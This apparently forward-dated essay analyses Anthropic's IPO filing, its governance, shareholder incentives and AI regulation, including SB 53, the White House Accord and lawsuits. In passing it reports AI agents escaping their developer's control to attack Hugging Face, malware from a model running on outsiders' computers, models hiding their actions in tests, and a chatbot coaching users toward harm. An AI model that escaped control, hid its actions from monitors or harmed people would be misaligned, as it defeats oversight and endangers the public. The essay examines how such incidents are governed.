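These warnings deserve more weight than an essay because Anthropic made them under legal liability, as *The State of AI* points out. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. But that also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, so a long list is weak evidence of care. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that, to sound like a normal business, the company downplayed both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

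The specific facts are more useful than the warnings. Without the listing, outsiders might not have learned in October that Anthropic had put off a training run, and they would know much less about its contracts. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Amodei's proposed speed limit would still allow Anthropic to close the loop as long as people took part. But investors who relied on the S-1 were paying for faster automated research, and they would get less of it under the limit.

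### Revenue and commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting change. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with its valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million. In the third quarter alone, it took in about $17 billion and lost $567 million on operations, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).

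The pressure to grow comes mainly from what the company has promised to spend on computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the terms of the SpaceXAI contract, and Mowshowitz quotes The Wall Street Journal on most of the other contracts.

| Supplier | Amount Anthropic has agreed to spend | Does the supplier make competing models? |
|---|---|---|
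| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes |
| Google | $111 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | No |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Yes |

Anthropic owes about $458 billion under these contracts, four-fifths of it to competitors. Reported totals go as high as $800 billion, probably because they include more contracts. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", so delaying a model wouldn't reduce those bills. The SpaceXAI contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

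Anthropic also depends on a few companies for its sales. About 48% of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of revenue. These companies could put more pressure on Anthropic than most shareholders can, because they can take their business elsewhere.

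Anthropic can still afford to wait. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Six months of payments to SpaceXAI would use about a seventh of that, and it could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. The listing has since added to its reserves, making a delay easier to pay for. But the danger builds gradually, because Anthropic must keep growing for years to meet commitments of this size. Each time it considers waiting, it will have to weigh the risk that customers who leave won't come back.

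### Who controls the company

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
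| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Shareholders use the general vote to elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. So public investors can vote, but they can't elect any director against the founders' wishes.

The founders are protected from shareholders' votes, but they still have a financial interest in the share price. At the end of September, each held more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares, so a falling price would make it harder to keep researchers.

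The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to represent people other than Anthropic's investors. Anthropic created it with five trustees who had no financial interest in the company, and gave it the right to elect a growing number of directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as Anthropic's main innovation on the ordinary public benefit corporation. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but they could replace the directors they elect with people who would.

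The Trust's right to choose directors matters only if the trustees use it. Shortly before the listing, the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, as loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and Dario Amodei could break a tie. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows about testing dangerous products, but neither man is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

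Others can also change the Trust's powers. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. Before the listing, Loops found no such procedure in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. According to Mowshowitz, the structure in the S-1 lets the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

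Public investors therefore can't remove the trustees for being too cautious. But the trustees can't reliably impose caution on founders and employees who are united, which is how OpenAI's board lost in 2023. The arrangement protects safety much better from impatient shareholders than from the people who run Anthropic.

That balance will change as the founders leave. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. The Trust should be more powerful then than it is now, though the most dangerous stage of AI development may already be over.

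The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. At most listed companies, only independent directors could sit on that committee.

### If a shareholder sued over a delay

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

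Suppose the board holds back a finished model for six months because it hides some of its actions in tests. A rival releases a similar model, Anthropic loses customers, its share price falls, and a shareholder sues the directors for failing to balance those interests properly. Under Delaware's corporation law, a court would ask four questions:

1. *Does the shareholder own enough to sue?* At a listed company, the people suing must together own either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $106.45 a share, they would need about 18,800 shares. An investment fund could easily qualify, but most individuals couldn't.
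2. *Were the directors well informed?* The court would want to see the test results, estimates of the lost revenue and any discussion of alternatives, such as releasing the model to a few customers.
3. *Did any director have a conflict of interest?* A director with a large stake in the rival would have one. Owning Anthropic's own shares doesn't normally count, and the founders would lose money from the delay like everyone else.
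4. *Was the decision so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it?* Six months to repair a deceptive model would pass this test easily.

Anthropic's board would almost certainly win. Directors of an ordinary company probably would too, because they could argue that a disaster would be bad for business in the long run. The two cases differ when caution will clearly leave shareholders worse off. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge told the directors of Craigslist, an ordinary for-profit company, that they couldn't defend the site's community culture at the expense of its value to shareholders. Anthropic's directors could admit that a delay would lose money permanently, provided they had weighed that loss against the danger.

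The same law would protect the directors if they released the model too soon. A shareholder who complained that they had neglected humanity would face the same four questions, and the directors would need only an informed and defensible reason for going ahead. People who own no shares can't sue over this duty, though victims could sue Anthropic for the harm itself. The terms of OpenAI's 2025 conversion are stricter on paper, because attorneys general can enforce them.

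Shareholders would have a much stronger case if Anthropic had misled them. They could sue for fraud, for example, if it told investors that a model had passed a safety test the company never ran, and the shares fell when the truth came out. This gives a listed developer a good reason to be honest about its precautions. But American courts usually dismiss suits over vague assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously, so a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

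### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei announced the delayed training run on 30 November. They had previously closed at $91.88 and opened roughly 7% higher (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). About ten minutes later they were up 8.85% (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价上涨8.85% 重回100美元/股上方*, 2026), at just over $100. They closed up 15.9% (MarketBeat, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*), at $106.45.

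It is tempting to conclude that investors rewarded caution, but several other things could have moved the price:

- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its main global index at the close that day, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares.
- An analyst estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach about $89 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October.
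- The price was already rising. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that this was the second trading day in a row with a gain of more than 10%.
- Over the weekend, according to Nolan, people in the industry passed on rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic didn't confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Anyone who bought shares because of them was betting on a more powerful model, not a safer one.

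The delay itself was also partly old news, because Anthropic had mentioned it in the S-1 five weeks earlier.

Economists isolate the effect of an announcement by estimating how a share normally moves with the market, then measuring how far it departed from that on the day. They usually need months of past prices, but Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, and its price was volatile during that time. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a high of $115.10 on the first day and a low of $73.85 six days later, a fall of 36%. On 3 December the shares rose another 9.3%.

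Few of Anthropic's shares were available to trade, which makes such swings more likely. At $83 each, $81.3 billion buys about 980 million shares, or roughly 7% of the company. Many existing shareholders couldn't sell until 15 December.

Even if the delay did cause the share price to rise, the rise would be hard to interpret. Some investors may believe that a cautious company will get on better with regulators, and others may expect Amodei's proposed law to hold back Anthropic's competitors. The price suggests that the six-week delay did not cause a panic, but it is not evidence of how shareholders would react to a six-month delay, or to a delay while a rival was taking Anthropic's customers.

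The offer price is no better as evidence. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, well below the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that reporters had expected in October. But technology shares had been falling for weeks, and American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), so nobody can tell how much of the difference, if any, came from Anthropic's legal form.

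According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei proposed for the law partly because investors want fast releases. That is possible, but Anthropic's rivals had adopted no such wait, so fear of falling behind them would explain the short wait just as well.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI decided not to list in 2026. Altman called it a bad year to do so because of the company's safety work. He may have believed that managers can't repair their safety systems properly while selling shares and answering to new investors. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait, since an S-1 would have had to describe the attack on Hugging Face and the investigations that followed. So his remark is weak evidence that a listing makes a developer less careful.

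OpenAI also has to answer to investors, even though it is private. Their returns have had no limit since the 2025 conversion, so they have the same interest in growth as Anthropic's shareholders. By staying private, OpenAI avoids a daily share price and quarterly results, but the public learns less about its contracts, losses and dependence on particular customers.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta have been listed for years. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising and Meta earns nearly all of it that way, so the safety of their AI models has little effect on the value of their shares. If a scandal drove away a tenth of Claude's customers, it would badly hurt Anthropic's investors, while the same loss for Gemini would barely affect Alphabet's profits. Founders control most of the votes at both Alphabet and Meta and have used them to defeat outside shareholders' proposals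 for reports on AI risks.

A listing doesn't guarantee openness about incidents either. Alphabet had been publicly traded for more than twenty years when Gemini broke into three companies, but Google disclosed this only after a newspaper asked about it. Anthropic published its first three breaches within a week of finding them, while it was still private.

### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

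A listed company has to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. Mythos 5's malicious software ran on 15 computers that belonged to other people, which was serious for their owners but hardly enough to change the value of a trillion-dollar company. The SEC also requires companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule is about attacks on a company's own systems and data, so it would cover the theft of Anthropic's model weights but not a break-in by Claude at another company.

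Investors are most likely to notice failures that affect a company's finances. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists the consequences of a model going wrong, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and the loss of customers' trust. Shareholders have good reason to want Anthropic to prevent these, but less reason to worry about slow or scattered damage. The New Republic notes that Anthropic admits nobody yet fully understands how regular use of its products affects mental health and cognitive development. Any harm from that use may never cost Anthropic anything if it is hard to trace to one company.

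Very large disasters have the opposite problem, because most of the damage lies beyond what shareholders can lose. Suppose that releasing a model a month early adds one chance in a thousand of a disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. If Anthropic is worth $1.3 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is $1.3 billion, while everyone else's is $20 billion. Anthropic took in more than $5 billion a month in the third quarter, so an extra month of selling a better model might well be worth more than $1.3 billion to its owners. They would then gain from the early release, even though it would leave the world as a whole much worse off in expectation.

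The risk of extinction would affect the share price even less. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. The same is true of every other investment, so the risk gives nobody a reason to sell Anthropic shares and buy government bonds. The shares could reach a record high even if every buyer agreed with Evan Hubinger that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is above 10%.

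Large index funds have more reason than most investors to care about harm to others, because they own shares in thousands of companies that a rogue model might damage. If an Anthropic model attacked some of those companies, a fund that had to buy Anthropic's shares on 30 November would lose money on its other holdings, even if Anthropic profited from the model. But such a fund can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and it can't easily sell its shares while the company remains in the index.

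## Laws, regulators and the White House Accord

When a company's owners don't pay for the harm it does to others, lawmakers can make the company prevent or pay for that harm. Supporters of careful leadership describe the leading labs as both accountable and law-abiding. These are separate claims, because a company can obey every law and still answer to nobody if the laws require little of it. A developer is accountable only if somebody else sets the rules, checks whether it follows them, and imposes a penalty it wants to avoid if it breaks them. The labs also help shape the rules, so their lobbying matters as much as their compliance.

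### What the rules require

The United States has no general law on frontier AI safety, but it has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and laws in a few states. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models. Several of these rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train its model.

| | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Highest penalty | In force |
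|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee | An evaluator the company chooses | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
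| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers in the EU market, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and respect copyright; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

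Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's safeguards. The developer writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for not following that framework. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to meet the law, and one of Nathan Calvin's complaints was that this document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy. If California accused Anthropic of breaking its framework, the company would probably be judged against the weaker document.

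California's SB 53 also sets a high threshold for a catastrophe. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Broadly, a developer must report an incident if it injures someone, if it is a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

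The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size, and only the European fine is large enough to affect when they release a model. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, it would take in enough to pay California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum, 3% of turnover, would be about $2 billion.

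### The wording of the Accord

President Trump signed the Accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of its single page, which lists four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
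2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

These layers address failures that have already happened. OpenAI hadn't used its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and staff who saw warnings didn't pass them on to anyone who understood them. A company that followed the first two layers properly would have had a good chance of stopping the agents earlier.

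But nobody can make a company follow the four layers. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) notes that the document has no legal weight and uses the word "should" for the layers, which makes them sound like advice. The document's last sentence is firmer, and in it the signatories declare that their companies "are committed to doing this". However, they set no deadline and name no regulator, and none of the layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

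The auditor also has the narrow task of assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could approve a weak control that worked as planned.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". David Sacks supported it even though it recommends outside assessments, which he had previously dismissed as "pseudoscience". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

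The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This does not commit them to supporting such a law, though it will be harder for them to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable. The promise could also gain some legal force indirectly, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often pursued companies that broke their own published privacy promises, and a signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent evaluator could face a similar case.

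### Enforcement so far

The FTC has opened an inquiry into the leading labs, and European regulators have requested information. Both are ways to gather evidence and don't mean that a company has broken the law. Other parties have made specific accusations, but no court had ruled on any of them by mid-November 2026.

| Who is accusing whom | Main allegation | What they want | Status in mid-November |
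|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project against OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI broke its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53 | An investigation | OpenAI denies it; the state won't confirm or deny an investigation |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman, June | They misled the public about ChatGPT's safety | Among other things, no new models without outside oversight | Request pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned | Pending |
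| Four nonprofits against five developers, 12 November | The companies are building systems they can't control | A halt to more capable models | Pending |
| California against OpenAI, 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | Court-ordered changes, profits and penalties | Pending |

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was the first to publicly allege a breach of SB 53. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that risk level, and that the group saw no sign of them. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require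 those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

OpenAI may be right about what it intended, but it wrote the ambiguous rule and then explained it in the report it published with the model, when a strict reading would have been inconvenient. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could have required OpenAI to do so.

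### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, based his case on older and broader laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The Unfair Competition Law covers breaches of other statutes and also unfair or misleading conduct that no AI law mentions. Bonta can therefore challenge the attack on Hugging Face even if SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it.

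According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person it found OpenAI had misled. The court's power to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more than the money.

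One of those defendants is the OpenAI Foundation. Bonta had accepted its supervision of the company as a condition of the 2025 conversion, thirteen months before he sued them both.

In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". METR and Redwood couldn't test that explanation because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover it. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which may show whether managers left out monitoring to save time.

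OpenAI has been less open than its public reports suggest, if California's account is accurate. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) relays the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both statements could be partly true, because a company can publish a long technical report and still withhold the records showing who made a decision.

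OpenAI also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta also had breaches, though none they have described was as large. Their failures don't excuse OpenAI's, but they are a reason for the state to investigate those labs too. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports.

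### The nonprofits' suit to halt development

The nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate order against developing or deploying any system more capable than the companies' current best. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and much of their evidence is the companies' own warnings. The complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

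This argument is easy to make because executives warn of catastrophe, but the nonprofits face a hurdle that Bonta doesn't. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert its own resources to respond. The nonprofits would then still have to persuade a judge that harm which mostly hasn't happened yet justifies stopping five of the country's most valuable businesses from improving their main products.

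Antitrust law makes it hard for the five defendants to agree to slow down, but a court can order them all to stop at once. An order of this kind would preserve their present ranking, since each would keep its current best model, but developers outside the case could keep catching up.

### Which laws the labs supported

Anthropic has supported more regulation than its main rivals have. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported from unnamed sources that the company angered White House officials by lobbying Congress in May 2025 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53 before the bill became law. It said it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Amodei says the company also helped pass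 the New York and Illinois laws.

OpenAI has been more selective. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. In August 2025 it asked the governor to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European ones. This could remove duplicate paperwork but also replace a strict rule with a looser one.

Meta opposed SB 1047 too, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Musk had supported SB 1047, but Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that his company sued to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, arguing that the law would destroy trade secrets. xAI may lawfully challenge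 that law in court, but it can't also cite the law as evidence that it accepts scrutiny.

The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 a group called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Meta put $65 million into its own political effort. It later withdrew $25 million, according to a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

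The political spending suggests that AI companies expect legislation to affect them. It also weakens the idea that outside authorities discipline the labs, because the labs and their investors help choose the lawmakers. Anthropic's donation also bought influence, even though it was in support of stricter rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review the developers.

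Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes the conditions for stopping a model:

- The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce must persuade a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension, and no other federal agency may suspend the model on its own.

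The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it would also stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. If he is right and the bill had been in force in November, it could have blocked the order that the nonprofits are seeking against Anthropic and its competitors.

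Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points out that only four months earlier, Anthropic had said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that statement only if it counts as a strong law. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, thought the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws.

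Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and saying that Anthropic had done more than other frontier labs. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the summer, because it gave the government almost no power to write new rules and much less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He added that these limits might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use such powers responsibly.

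Anthropic has good reason for that distrust. The government blacklisted it in February after the dispute over military uses of Claude. In June, export controls made two of its models unavailable for 19 days, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A court hearing would protect developers from a president who wanted to punish them for their politics, but the bill goes well beyond that. Congress could let an agency suspend a model at once and give the developer a hearing within days. This would guard against abuse without leaving a dangerous model running during the legal dispute.

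Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to most of these criticisms. He said the company would revise the override to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody could meet it. He also pointed to provisions added since the summer that would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model and require developers to report any model that broke containment and reached outside systems. The reporting rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, so on this point the draft was stronger than the California law it would have replaced.

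Bullock also complained that the government wouldn't license the evaluators. Labs would choose and pay them, so evaluators could compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome review. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent this.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. That is a harsh reading of a discussion draft, which is normally limited to what its drafters think can pass. But Anthropic opened the negotiation with less than it had said was necessary, when the summer's incidents had made lawmakers more willing to act. Amodei's principles for a law, published in November, were considerably stricter than the draft.

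### Regulatory capture

David Sacks and other critics accuse Anthropic of using fear to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. The size thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act give this accusation little support, since a start-up earning $20 million a year would escape the main duties of both laws. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover a company training very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

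The spending test makes Anthropic's proposal tougher than California's law on companies that spend heavily but earn little. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a dangerous model while its revenue was far below California's threshold.

Rules weigh more heavily on the smallest companies they cover. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at its recent rate. A business of that size can still afford it. The EU's rules can cover smaller companies, since even the extra duties depend on a model's power rather than its maker's revenue. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold based on a fixed number of training operations will also cover more companies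 each year. But the leading American labs didn't write the EU's law, and Meta, one of the largest, has resisted its code.

Smaller companies have a better complaint about rules they can't read, since a company that knows what reviewers want can prepare its next model accordingly, while a newcomer has to guess. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had welcomed it, but the government kept the details private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies discussed the framework at the White House in August and that smaller labs were unhappy. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

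The leading labs can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Under the Accord they set their own standards and choose their own auditors, and under Anthropic's draft they would pay their evaluators and rarely face a shutdown. Such rules could let large companies claim public approval without giving anyone the power to stop them, though they wouldn't keep small rivals out. The evidence for this form of capture is stronger than for the one Sacks described.

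Defenders of regulation reply that a careful developer needs binding rules to protect it from less careful competitors. If proper monitoring delays each model by a month, for example, a company that monitors alone may lose customers to faster rivals, but if every company has to do it, none gains by skipping it. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53, warning that without a law labs might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. Gan's model also supports this argument, since one lab's restraint reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

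This protection covers only the precautions a law requires and the companies it can reach. Under SB 53, a competitor cannot gain time by publishing its risk assessment late, but it can by monitoring fewer of its tests. American states also have little power over a Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. Within the United States, a developer that wants protection from competitors that take fewer precautions has a reason to support strict enforcement, even against itself, but Anthropic's draft provided for less strict enforcement than the FRONTIER Act.

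## The proposal that a careful developer should stop instead

A careful developer could stop building frontier AI without waiting for the government to restrain everyone. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Dickens (2026) calls on one leading company, no matter which, to close and announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that the company doesn't want to be responsible for the result.

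Dickens made the proposal in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. He saw almost no chance that any company would follow it, but thought it was a better plan than racing ahead with some safety research on the side. One reader suggested using it as a benchmark that any plan to prevent an AI catastrophe should at least match.

### Ways of stopping

Closing completely would end a company's safety research. Dickens accepts that loss because he doubts that the companies' research reduces the danger much. He also suggests that the company could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money runs out. In the discussion under *A frontier AI company should shut down*, readers proposed milder versions. A company could keep selling its current models but train no better ones, or stop pretraining and only refine the models it has.

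Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need to work near the frontier. This argument is weak against the milder versions of the proposal, because Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, a company that stopped today would still have plenty to study. It would eventually need access to more capable models, which Dickens thinks it could arrange with other companies. METR already has such access at Anthropic, though labs might be less willing to give it to a former competitor.

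Anthropic could probably stop lawfully, because its directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit. They can end training without anyone else's approval. Dissolving the company would require a shareholders' vote under Delaware law, but the founders hold just over half of the general vote.

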